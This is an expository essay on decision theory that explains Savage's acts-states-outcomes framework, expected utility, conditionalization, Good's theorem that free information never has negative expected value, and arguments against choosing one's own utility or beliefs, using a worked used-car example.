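# Good's theorem and the rule against choosing one's own utility or beliefs

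## What a decision problem takes as given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most decision theorists assume that an agent has beliefs and desires of various strengths, and that it chooses well when its choice fits both. They take the beliefs and desires as given. The problem is harder when the agent can change them before choosing, for example by looking something up or by taking a pill that makes it care less. Two principles, which use the same few definitions, apply to such cases: a theorem about free information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, and a rule against choosing one's own utility function or beliefs.

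### Acts, states and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, introduced it with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These are the acts, the things the agent can choose. Whether the egg is good or rotten is the state, which the agent cannot choose and is unsure of. An act and a state together produce an outcome: a six-egg omelet, for instance, or no omelet and five good eggs wasted. (The saucer is a way of getting information, at the price of some washing-up.)

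Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, and an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

Savage counted anything that may happen to the person as part of an outcome, including health, the approval of friends and the will of God. A table that omits something the agent cares about therefore describes the wrong problem. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. If a prisoner cares only about his own sentence, confessing is better whatever his partner does. If he also cares about his partner's sentence, each outcome must list both sentences, and silence may be the better choice.

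An act can also be a whole plan. For Savage, "Break the egg into the bowl, and if that spoils the omelet, have toast" is a single act, even though it has several stages. He conceded that nobody could plan a life, or even a picnic, this way, but he thought the theory should still study the single plan. Because plans count as acts, the same decision table can include both gathering information before acting on it and acting at once.

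### The used car

A buyer is considering a used car. She thinks it is sound with probability 0.6 and faulty with probability 0.4. A sound car would be worth +10 to her, a faulty one −10, and walking away 0.

| | Car is sound (0.6) | Car is faulty (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +10 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the cells come from her utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much she wants it. The numbers above the columns come from her probability function, which assigns each proposition her degree of belief in it, between 0 for certainty that it is false and 1 for certainty that it is true. Philosophers call these degrees of belief credences. The expected utility of an act A is the average of its utilities over the states, with each state's probability as the weight:

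EU(A) = P(S₁) · U(A, S₁) + P(S₂) · U(A, S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) · U(A, Sₙ)

Here P(S₁) is the agent's credence in the state S₁, and U(A, S₁) is the utility of the outcome that A produces in that state. For the buyer,

EU(buy) = 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−10) = 2

EU(refuse) = 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 0 = 0

An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore buys. Schwarz points out that the word "expected" is a little misleading, since the buyer will end up with +10 or −10 and cannot end up with 2. The 2 is a score for ranking acts. It is also what the average result would tend towards over many purchases of this kind, which Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains with a baseball player's hits per game. With credence p in a sound car, the score for buying is 20p − 10, so buying beats refusing when p is greater than one half.

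The buyer chooses only the row in this table. She does not control whether the car is sound. She also does not choose the two functions, though in a different sense, because they are facts about her that the formula uses as inputs. Writing 0.9 above the first column would raise the score for buying from 2 to 8 without changing the condition of the engine.

Beliefs and desires can still be criticized. A credence of 0.6 may be foolish for anyone who has heard the car start. Schwarz distinguishes three questions: how to act in light of one's beliefs and goals, what to believe, and what to want. Expected utility is used to answer the first, relative to whatever beliefs and goals the agent has.

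### Where the numbers come from

Few people could report by introspection that a faulty car is worth exactly −10 to them. Decision theorists instead derive such numbers from preferences, using representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one for utility in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities, and it places four conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences do not form cycles. If B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Mixing each of two lotteries, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery does not change which one the agent prefers. If the agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function whose expectation ranks all the lotteries as the agent does. Savage went further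 and derived a utility function and a probability function together, from preferences among acts to which nobody has attached probabilities. A buyer who would rather stake a prize on the car's being sound than on its being faulty reveals that she thinks "sound" more probable. If she is also indifferent between walking away and a fair coin toss between a sound car and a faulty one, then the utility of walking away is halfway between the utilities of the two cars, as 0 is between +10 and −10.

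In Savage's theorem, preferences determine the probability function uniquely, but they determine utility only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. Multiplying the buyer's utilities by 5 and adding 100 changes the outcomes to 150, 100 and 50. Buying then scores 110 and refusing 100, so the ranking is the same. An agent that doubled all its utilities would gain nothing, since it would have the same desires in smaller units. Changing a single utility, however, can change the decision. If a faulty car counted as −20 on the original scale and the other utilities stayed the same, the order of the three outcomes would be unchanged, but buying would score −2 and the buyer should refuse.

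Philosophers disagree about what the theorems show. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* distinguishes the view that preferences define an agent's utility function from the view that they are evidence of something already there, such as strength of desire. It also finds an ambiguity in the instruction to maximize expected utility. The narrow reading is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation". The wide reading is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". The two differ when desires can change. A buyer who stopped minding faulty cars and then bought one would satisfy the wide reading as well as a buyer who weighed the risk and kept her desires. Only the narrow reading requires an agent to use the functions it actually has, and Good's theorem and the rule both depend on that requirement.

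### Why the states must not depend on the act

The table for the car has one probability above each column, and the calculation uses the same probabilities for both rows. This is valid only if buying the car does not change the probability that it is sound. Decision theorists call this assumption act-state independence. It is plausible here because the car's condition is already determined when the buyer decides.

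Comparing options state by state can fail badly when the choice affects which state occurs. Titelbaum borrows the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student takes "pass" and "fail" as his states. Passing is worth 18 if he studies and 20 if he doesn't, because studying is a chore; failing is worth −5 if he studies and −3 if he doesn't. Not studying is better by 2 in each state, so it comes out ahead by 2 whatever probabilities he gives the states, provided he uses the same ones for both options. He concludes that he should not study, but his reasoning ignores the effect of studying on whether he passes.

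The remedy in Savage's framework is to redefine the columns. Suppose the student has credence 0.4 that he would pass whether or not he studied, 0.5 that he would pass only if he studied, and 0.1 that he would fail either way. What he does tonight does not affect which of these is true.

| | Would pass either way (0.4) | Would pass only by studying (0.5) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
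| Study | 18 | 18 | −5 |
| Don't study | 20 | −3 | −3 |

Studying now has expected utility 15.7 and not studying 6.2.

Savage had a deeper reason for needing states to be independent of acts. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, lets an agent comparing two acts ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. This would be a mistake if the choice between the acts could make that state more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a difficulty for Savage, who wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences: whoever draws up the table must already know which states the agent believes to be independent of its acts. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to measure belief, but a weaker objection to using the formula when an agent already has its credences and wants to know how to act on them.

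Richard Jeffrey's 1965 framework drops the requirement by weighting each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. The student could then keep "pass" and "fail" as his columns and use 0.9 as the probability of passing in one row and 0.4 in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the two formulas agree whenever acts and states are probabilistically independent and each act has one definite outcome in each state. The car example meets both conditions.

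### Changing one's beliefs by learning

The buyer's credence of 0.6 can change. Suppose a mechanic can inspect the car and will report either a pass or a fail. The two possible reports form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The buyer believes that three quarters of sound cars and one eighth of faulty cars pass this inspection.

Of a hundred cars like this one, 60 are sound, and 45 of those pass. The other 40 are faulty, and 5 of those pass. So 50 cars pass, and 45 of them are sound. If the buyer learns that her car has passed, her credence that it is sound should rise from 0.6 to 45/50, or 0.9. Of the 50 cars that fail, 15 are sound, so if she learns that her car has failed, her credence should drop to 0.3. At that credence buying has expected utility −4, and she should not buy the car.

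This way of revising beliefs is conditionalization. On learning a proposition E, the agent replaces its credence in every proposition A with the earlier conditional probability of A given E:

P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The formula applies when the agent becomes certain of E and had previously given E a probability above zero. In the buyer's case, P(sound and pass) is 0.45 and P(pass) is 0.5, and dividing the first by the second again gives 0.9.

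Conditionalization changes the agent's probability function, but the agent does not choose the result. The buyer's present function already determines what her later function will be after a pass and after a fail, and she does not control which of these the inspection reports. She can decide whether to have the car inspected, but she cannot decide to end up with a probability of 0.9. Her utilities also stay the same. A faulty car is still worth −10 to her after she learns that this one is probably faulty.

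### The theorem and the rule

Good's theorem combines this account of learning with Savage's account of choice. It concerns free information, which is true information that costs nothing and leaves the acts, the states and the utilities of the outcomes unchanged. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, count as a cost anything the agent would regard as one, including lost time and lost opportunities. They add that making the observation must not affect any event on which an act's success depends, although it may well affect what the agent believes about those events.

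According to Good's theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditionalization never expects, by its current utility and probability functions, to do worse by taking free information before it acts. The rule is that an agent may use its current functions to choose among its acts, but may not choose the functions themselves to raise its expected utility.

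## The rule against choosing one's own utility or probability function

The rule can refer to three different claims. The first is a modelling convention that the utility and probability functions are inputs to the calculation of expected utility, and only the act varies. This convention only settles which questions a decision table is used to answer. The second is a result with a short proof: judged by the functions an agent has now, replacing one of them for its effect on the agent's own choice never helps. The result holds whenever its conditions are met, though real cases may not meet them. The third is a norm of rationality: people should not let what they can get shape what they want, or let what they want shape what they believe, though they often do.

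### The functions as inputs

The used-car buyer varied only her act, and economists usually do the same. In his chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman writes that they tend to assume implicitly, among other things, that an agent's preferences are stable and already known when it chooses. He thinks they assume this mainly to make the theory usable and to set aside other questions about decision-making. He sees nothing irrational in deliberating about one's preferences or changing them.

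Savage deliberately changed his own functions. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recounts Savage's encounter in Paris with the economist Maurice Allais, who had devised a set of choices between gambles. Savage's first answers were inconsistent, and when he learned this he revised them until they were consistent. He expected users of his theory to do the same, checking their snap judgments against one another and adjusting them before they calculated anything. The convention allows such changes as long as they are finished before the calculation begins. Savage, however, was trying to be consistent, not to find the function that would give him the highest score.

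### Why exchanging a function never helps

Write EU for expected utility computed with the present functions, and let A* be an act that maximizes it. Then

EU(A*) ≥ EU(B) for every available act B.

Suppose the agent replaces its utility function, its probability function or both, and then takes whichever act is best by the new functions. That act was already available, so by the inequality its present expected utility is at most EU(A*). If the act was also best by the present functions, the agent loses no expected utility. Otherwise it loses the difference between EU(A*) and the act's present expected utility.

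For the buyer, EU(A*) is 2. Here is what happens if she changes one number at a time.

| What she changes | Best act afterwards | Score by the new functions | Score by the present functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buy | 2 | 2 |
| Credence in a sound car to 0.9 | Buy | 8 | 2 |
| Credence in a sound car to 0.3 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of refusing to 5 | Refuse | 5 | 0 |
| Utility of a faulty car to +10 | Buy | 10 | 2 |

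Such an exchange probably looks attractive because of the third column. The credence of 0.9 and the liking for faulty cars raise the score there, but she still buys the same car. The credence of 0.3 and the taste for refusing are worse, because they change her decision and lower her score in the last column from 2 to 0. No exchange could raise that score above 2, since her only two acts score 2 and 0.

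The proof holds only if the exchange affects the outcome solely through the act the agent then chooses. If other people can see the exchange and respond to it, or if the agent enjoys having the new taste, the outcomes differ from those in the table.

The new functions must also be the same in every state. The inspection lowered the buyer's credence to 0.3 only for cars that failed. A buyer who adopts 0.3 without an inspection turns down every car like this one, including the sound ones.

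Finally, the agent must be able to act well on the functions it already has. A nervous buyer who would refuse to buy anything that scored only 2 might be better off with a credence of 0.9, because she would then buy. But the change would only raise her score from 0 to 2, which she could have got by acting on the functions she already had.

### Scoring by the functions one ends up with

A defender of swapping could object that the proof uses the old functions to evaluate the new ones. The alternative is to score each option by the utility function the agent will have after taking it. Suppose utilities go up to 100 and one option is a pill that makes the agent rate every outcome at 100. The expected utility of taking the pill is then 100, whatever the states and their probabilities, and no other option can have a higher one. By this standard, the buyer should take the pill without looking at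 the car, and a person whose house is on fire should take it too. Removing the upper limit does not help, because for every pill there would be a stronger one and no option would be best.

The same trick works with beliefs. If the buyer scored her options by whatever credence she ended up with, she should become certain that the car is sound, because that would raise the score for buying from 2 to 10 without changing the car.

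Richard Holton draws a similar consequence in his preface to a later edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a study of how desires and beliefs go wrong. If satisfying desires is all that matters, changing a desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to fit the desire. If people's desires adapted without limit, anything would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying their desires would give no reason to do one thing for them rather than another. *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (Elster 1982) quotes Isaiah Berlin using the same form of argument about freedom. Berlin objected that if being free meant getting what one wants, he could free people by conditioning them out of the wants he had decided not to satisfy.

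The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the pill's 100 is not comparable with the buyer's present numbers. This is a further problem for the proposal, because without a common scale an agent cannot compare options scored by different functions, and doubling every utility would count as a gain. The argument rules out leaving the whole judgment to whatever function the agent ends up with. It does not show that an agent should ignore what it will want later. Someone could supply a common scale, exclude pills of this kind and give later desires some weight.

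### If the functions only describe preferences

Even before reaching the proof, some economists would reject the idea of choosing a function. In the 1930s Paul Samuelson set out to replace talk of subjective preferences with observable choices. Suppose that whenever a person picks x from a set that also contains y, she never picks y alone from any set that contains x. An economist can then construct a complete and transitive ranking from her choices. Binmore notes that Frank Ramsey had earlier proposed a similar approach to belief, deducing a person's credences from the bets she makes. Weymark (2021), in *Vaihinger's Fictionalism Meets Binmore's Knowledge-as-Commitment*, similarly states Savage's theorem as the claim that an agent who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she had a utility function and a probability function.

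If that is all there is to having a utility or probability function, choosing one is not a separate act. A buyer who "adopts" a credence of 0.3 and refuses the car has only refused the car. An observer would need to see a pattern of choices to tell whether she had adopted the credence or a taste for refusing, because the refusal alone is consistent with both.

Part of this argument holds on any view of the functions. Hausman imagines an agent, Jill, who lists foods on lined paper, with the ones she prefers on higher lines, and then numbers the lines from the bottom up. These numbers are her utilities. They record her ranking, so writing larger ones would not get her better food. On this account, people do not pursue utility as a good alongside health or money, so they gain nothing by having more of it.

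The claim that preferences are nothing more than choices is much harder to defend, and Hausman rejects it. Romeo poisons himself when he could have eloped with Juliet, because he believes she is dead. If choice defined preference, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping. Economists can infer people's preferences from their choices only if they also assume something about those people's beliefs. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023) likewise treats preferences as mental states that cause choices. A drug could presumably alter such a state, and taking the drug would then be an act in its own right.

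Samuelson's followers also have to allow for the drug, since taking it today may change the pattern of someone's choices tomorrow. So the argument from revealed preference is sound for the moment of decision, when the act is the only thing to choose. It does not cover earlier acts that affect later functions, but the proof about exchanges does, within its conditions. That proof does not depend on any particular view of what preferences are.

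### The fox and the grapes

The norm concerns how wants and beliefs form. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, reviews Elster's distinction between a thin theory of rationality, which starts from given preferences and a set of feasible options, and a broad theory, which asks whether the beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. The convention and the result belong to the thin theory, while the norm belongs to the broad one and needs its own arguments.

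Binmore's (2009) version of the rule, which he calls Aesop's principle, is that an agent's preferences, its beliefs and its assessment of what is feasible should all be independent of each other. He introduces it in *Rational Decisions* with Aesop's fox, who could not reach some grapes and decided that they must be sour. The fox let the actions available to him affect his beliefs about the grapes. He would also break the principle if he decided that chickens must be available because they taste better than grapes, that the grapes within reach must be ripe because he likes ripe ones, or that he likes sour grapes best because he can probably get no others.

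The principle has easy counterexamples. Someone who prefers an ice cream to an umbrella may reverse this preference when it starts to rain, and nobody would call that irrational. Binmore replies that the preference for the umbrella is instrumental, because the person wants it in order to stay dry. The principle applies to intrinsic preferences, which nothing relevant to the decision could alter. One finds them by repeatedly asking why a person has a given preference. His example is a woman who likes short skirts because they are in fashion, likes being in fashion because she dislikes ridicule, and dislikes ridicule because it makes her less attractive to boys. Her liking for boys can serve as the intrinsic preference if nothing in the problem would change it.

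Describing consequences more finely, for example by distinguishing "an umbrella on a wet day" from "an umbrella on a sunny day", also removes many apparent violations. Critics say such devices make the theory tautological. Binmore is content with that because he wants a framework nobody will dispute, but he acknowledges that such a framework cannot model people who might choose to change their intrinsic preferences by taking up habits.

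Binmore uses the principle as a norm when he calls the fox irrational. But he also treats it as a condition for using the model when he says that an agent may have to work hard to formulate a problem in which the principle holds, and that in large and complicated worlds she will be unable to separate her preferences from her beliefs. Both uses are reasonable, but they need different support. A model may well be easier to apply when wants do not depend on what is feasible, but this is no evidence that a person whose wants have changed is irrational.

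### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster uses "sour grapes" for a change in what the fox wants, whereas in Binmore's version the fox changes his mind about how the grapes taste. Elster's example of a man who fails to get a promotion shows the difference. The man may say that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the facts. He may say that the top job was not worth having anyway, which Elster calls sour grapes, or adaptive preference formation. Or he may change his way of life to benefit from the leisure that a less prestigious job allows, which Elster calls character planning and does not think irrational.

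Sour grapes and character planning both bring desires closer to what is possible, but Elster distinguishes them mainly by how they come about. Sour grapes is a causal process that happens without the person's awareness, driven by the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. In character planning, the person understands why he is frustrated, wants to have different desires, and tries to acquire them, as the Stoics and Buddhists advised. The results often differ too. Sour grapes tends to change desires more than necessary, and it usually works by making the person think less of what he cannot have, while a planner tries to see more good in what he has.

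Elster also tentatively proposes a test that looks only at the preferences. A change in the feasible options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it should never reverse a strict preference. A fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to reverse that preference when he gives up on grapes. In another of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once imprisoned, he would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free man. If imprisonment had instead left him indifferent between freedom and captivity, and still unwilling to be a guard, Elster would count that as Stoic self-mastery. Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, also looks at the resulting preferences, and argues that only character planning leaves the agent with coherent ones.

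Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning in several ways that do not coincide. It is not enough to call sour grapes "causal", because deliberate planning also has causes. Nor is it enough to call it unconscious, since the desires for food and sleep usually arise unintentionally and there is nothing wrong with them. Elster also says that drives shape preferences in sour grapes, while a person's preferences about his own preferences shape them in character planning. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient and unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her preference about her own preferences has an effect here, but she has planned nothing. Colburn proposes instead that sour grapes depends on an influence that must stay hidden from the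 person it affects.

These objections damage Elster's account of autonomy more than they damage the use of his distinction here. The rule is about choosing one's utility or probability function, and in a case of sour grapes nobody chooses anything. The fox may be irrational, but he has not broken the rule. Someone who plans his character does make a choice, which the rule has to allow or forbid.

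### Cultivating tastes and convictions

People cultivate tastes and convictions when they learn to like olives, practise patience, or join a church in the hope that belief will follow. Many of them seem sensible to do so, and the rule would be a bad one if it forbade all of this.

In some of these cases, what a person fundamentally wants does not change. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of two lottery tickets. A person who is indifferent between them will strongly prefer one once she learns that it is the winner, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. Similarly, someone who tries opera and comes to prefer it may only have learned what opera is like.

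For the remaining cases, the reply is that cultivating a taste is an ordinary act, and an agent should judge it as it judges any other act, by its outcomes and with its present functions. Suppose that the car buyer can take an evening course in repairs at a cost of 1, and that she would come to enjoy the work. A faulty car would then mean pleasant weekends in the garage. She does not have this taste yet, but she already values enjoying her weekends, and by her present utility function a faulty car together with that enjoyment is worth +2. Taking the course and then buying has expected utility

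0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 2 − 1 = 5.8,

compared with 2 for buying without the course. She should enrol. The gain comes from a difference between the outcomes, which include everything that happens to her. She has used the same utility function throughout.

A free pill might instead merely stop her minding breakdowns. If she now cares only about having a car that runs, a faulty car is still worth −10 after the pill, so taking the pill gains her nothing. Her later contentment does not enter the calculation unless contentment is among the things she now values. If it is, she might value a faulty car with peace of mind at −8. Taking the pill and buying the car then scores 2.8, so she should take the pill.

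A conviction that comforts its holder can be valuable in the same way, although acting on a false one may harm her more than the comfort helps. Whether she can acquire a given taste or conviction is a separate question. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster retracts some of his earlier enthusiasm for character planning and argues that some states can result from a person's actions but can't be achieved by aiming at them. Holton's examples include an insomniac trying to fall asleep and a writer trying to be natural.

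Under this reply, there is no general ban on changing one's own functions, and even some pills are allowed. An agent may count the effects of a change as its present functions value them, but not the higher scores that come from using the new function. The proof about exchanges does not apply to the repair course, because the course affects the buyer's weekends as well as her choice of act. It also does not apply when a person gains because others see that her preferences have changed.

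The buyer also has to abandon the simple decision table. Savage's framework requires an outcome's utility to be independent of the act that leads to it, so she cannot give the single outcome "faulty car" one value with the course and another without it. She has to list "faulty car, enjoys repairs" as a separate outcome. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such redescriptions often work, but warn that they can become unwieldy.

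Redescribing outcomes can also hide a real inconsistency. In an example of Hausman's, Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. This cycle disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes. To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this standard, the buyer may count enjoyable weekends as a difference. But applying the standard requires a view about which differences are worth caring about, and consistency alone does not provide one.

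The reply also assumes that the present functions are the right ones to judge by. This is often harmless, because the wish to change is itself a present desire. If a smoker wants to lose his craving, his present utility function can already rank losing it as a gain. The difficult cases are those in which a person's present function ranks the change as a loss but the later function would rank it as a gain. The proof shows only that the change is a loss by the present function, so the person's later self could accept the proof and still be glad of the change.

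## Good's theorem on free information

The proof about exchanges showed that replacing a probability function never helps, but it covered only new functions that are the same in every state. An agent that looks something up before deciding and conditionalizes on the result also ends up with a new function, but which function it gets depends on which state is actual. Good's theorem concerns changes of belief of this second kind, so the proof doesn't imply that looking things up is pointless.

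### Ayer's challenge

Good started from a question A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says that anyone working out a probability should take into account all the available evidence. Ayer asked what could justify preferring probabilities based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells his example. Someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins is p₁ given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and p₂ given that and many other facts about the race. Anyone would rather bet on the basis of p₂. Ayer, who was attacking the logical conception of probability, saw nothing in it to justify this preference. On that conception, a probability is a relation between a statement and a body of evidence, and the meanings of the two determine its value,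 so p₁ and p₂ are each exactly right relative to the evidence they are based on.

C. D. Broad had already discussed the difficulty in 1914, and John Maynard Keynes had called it "highly perplexing" in 1921. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966), Patrick Suppes doubted Carnap's principle itself. He pointed out that scientists often estimate quantities from part of their data because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and that deductive logic does not require using all the available evidence.

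Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He treated gathering evidence as one of an agent's choices and compared its expected utility with that of deciding at once. He worked within Savage's theory, so the probabilities in his proof are the agent's degrees of belief.

### The statement

Suppose an agent faces a choice among some acts. It can choose now, or it can first find out which member of a partition E₁, E₂, …, Eₘ is true and then choose. The information is free. The agent will conditionalize on what it learns and will then take an act with the highest expected utility. Under these conditions,

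EU(learn, then choose) ≥ EU(choose now),

where the agent computes both sides with its present utility and probability functions. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information, so the theorem amounts to the claim that free information never has negative value.

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Good's theorem holds however the agent chooses among acts that tie for the highest expected utility.

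### A free inspection

A garage offers to inspect the used car for nothing. It passes a sound car with probability 0.8 and a faulty one with probability 0.2, which makes it a slightly different test from the mechanic's. The buyer's credence that the car is sound is still 0.6, so her credences in the four possible combinations are:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Faulty | 0.08 | 0.32 |

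The car passes with probability 0.56. If it does, her credence that it is sound rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. If it fails, her credence falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. Buying beats refusing only above one half, so she will buy after a pass and refuse after a fail. The expected utility of having the inspection and then choosing is

0.48 · 10 + 0.08 · (−10) + 0.44 · 0 = 4.

Without the inspection she would buy at an expected utility of 2. The information is therefore worth 2.

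The gain is easier to see if she splits each act's expected utility into the part from cars that pass and the part from cars that fail.

| | Part from passes | Part from fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in each column | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If she decides now, she must choose a whole row, and the better row totals 2. If she waits for the report, she can choose the better entry in each column. An infallible inspection would let her buy the car if and only if it is sound, for an expected utility of 0.6 · 10 = 6, so no report on the car's condition can be worth more than 6 − 2 = 4 to her.

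### The proof

The general proof does for any number of acts, states and results what the table does for the car. Let g(A, E) be the part of act A's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is E:

g(A, E) = P(S₁ and E) · U(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ and E) · U(A, Sₙ)

For the buyer, g(buy, pass) is 4 and g(buy, fail) is −2. Results with probability zero can be left out.

1. *Choosing now.* Exactly one of the results will occur, so the expected utility of an act is the sum of its parts: EU(A) = g(A, E₁) + … + g(A, Eₘ). Let A* be an act for which this sum is largest.

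2. *Choosing after a result.* On learning E, the agent's credence in each state S becomes P(S and E)/P(E). By its new credences, the expected utility of A is then g(A, E)/P(E). The divisor is the same for every act, so the agent takes an act for which g(A, E) is largest.

3. *Valuing the plan in advance.* The agent now expects the result E with probability P(E). Multiplying by P(E) cancels the division, so E contributes max g(A, E), the largest of the parts that any act has for that result. Hence EU(learn, then choose) = max g(A, E₁) + … + max g(A, Eₘ).

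4. *Comparing the two.* For each result E, the largest part is at least as large as the part belonging to A*, so max g(A, E) ≥ g(A*, E). Adding these inequalities over all the results gives EU(learn, then choose) ≥ EU(A*).

Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the formulas for the two options differ only in the order of two operations. An agent that decides now adds up each act's terms over the possible results and then picks the largest total, while an agent that learns before deciding picks the largest term for each result and then adds those up.

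Pettigrew also argues for the theorem informally, using Savage's sure-thing principle. In his version, an agent who would prefer one option to another whether she learned that a proposition was true or that it was false should already prefer that option. Whichever report the buyer receives, she will rate the choice she then makes at least as highly as the choice she would have made without the report. She should therefore be at least as willing to have the inspection as to do without it.

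### Where the proof uses the present functions

Throughout the proof, the agent uses the same function U to value acts now, to choose after the result, and to judge that later choice in advance. Suppose instead that visiting the garage would make the buyer dread breakdowns, so that afterwards a faulty car would be worth −100 to her. Even after a pass, buying would then be worth about −5.7 by her later functions, so she would refuse the car whatever the result. By her present functions, that plan is worth 0, whereas buying at once is worth 2.

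The weights on the results are her present probabilities of getting them, 0.56 for a pass and 0.44 for a fail. If she treated the pass as certain, she would score the inspection at about 7.1, more than complete knowledge of the car could give her. If she treated the fail as certain, she would score it at 0 and turn it down. The weights 0.56 and 0.44 are also the only ones on which the credences she might end up with average out to the credence she has now:

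0.56 · (0.48/0.56) + 0.44 · (0.12/0.44) = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6

The credences after each result are present conditional probabilities, which is why multiplying by P(E) undoes the division. A buyer whom garages made gloomy might drop to a credence of 0.4 even after a pass. She would then refuse every car, and she would do better by her present functions to stay away. Skyrms points out that the agent must also be certain, in advance, that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act. His example of a failure is a compulsive loser who conditionalizes correctly and then picks the worst act available. If the buyer were like that, she would buy only after a fail, and the inspection would bring her expected utility down from 2 to −2. (Conditionalization is more than the theorem strictly needs, since a weaker requirement, Condition M, can take its place.)

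An agent can calculate what it expects from learning in two ways. It can average the utility that its later choice will actually bring, or the scores that its later functions will give to that choice. Pettigrew notes that the two averages agree when the evidence is true and its possible contents form a partition, as in Good's theorem. When they disagree, he prefers the first, because the second can give a good score to a plan that the agent already knows will lose.

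Gathering the information must also leave the acts and states unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. His test gave him true information but used up the match. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence among the theorem's requirements, along with dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent will carry out the plan it now makes.

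### When free information is worth nothing

The inequality is strict, meaning that the information has positive value, exactly when some result the agent thinks possible would make another act better than the one it would choose now. A change in credence is not enough by itself. For example, an inspection that could only move the buyer's credence from 0.6 to 0.55 or to 0.7 would be worth nothing to her, since she would buy the car either way.

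Torsell and Skyrms both state the condition for a strict gain slightly too broadly. Torsell says the gain is strict unless the same acts are best after every result, and Skyrms says it is strict whenever the information has some probability of affecting the decision. Both conditions can fail when acts tie. Suppose a garage passes only a quarter of cars like this one. A pass would raise the buyer's credence to 0.9, and a fail would lower it to 0.5. After a fail, buying and refusing are equally good, so she might well refuse, and the report would then have affected her decision. But the expected utility of waiting for it is 0.25 · 8 + 0.75 · 0 = 2, the same as that of buying now. Pettigrew's condition, which depends on whether the act she would have chosen without the report is still among the best, gives the right answer here.

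### The convex curve

The theorem also has a geometric version, on a graph with the buyer's credence p that the car is sound on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical axis. Refusing is a horizontal line at 0. Buying is the straight line 20p − 10, which rises from −10 at p = 0 to +10 at p = 1 and crosses the refusing line at p = 1/2. An agent that always takes the better act gets the higher of the two values at each p, so its best attainable expected utility is 0 up to p = 1/2 and rises from there.

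This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The curve is convex for any list of acts, because each act gives a straight line and the upper boundary of a set of straight lines is always convex (*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, 2026).

The free inspection will move the buyer's credence either to about 0.27, where the best attainable expected utility is 0, or to about 0.86, where it is about 7.1. Her possible later credences average 0.6, so the expected utility of having the inspection is the height at 0.6 of the straight line joining these two points on the curve, which is 4. The curve's own height at 0.6 is 2, and the gap between the line and the curve there is the value of the information. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's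 value at the average.

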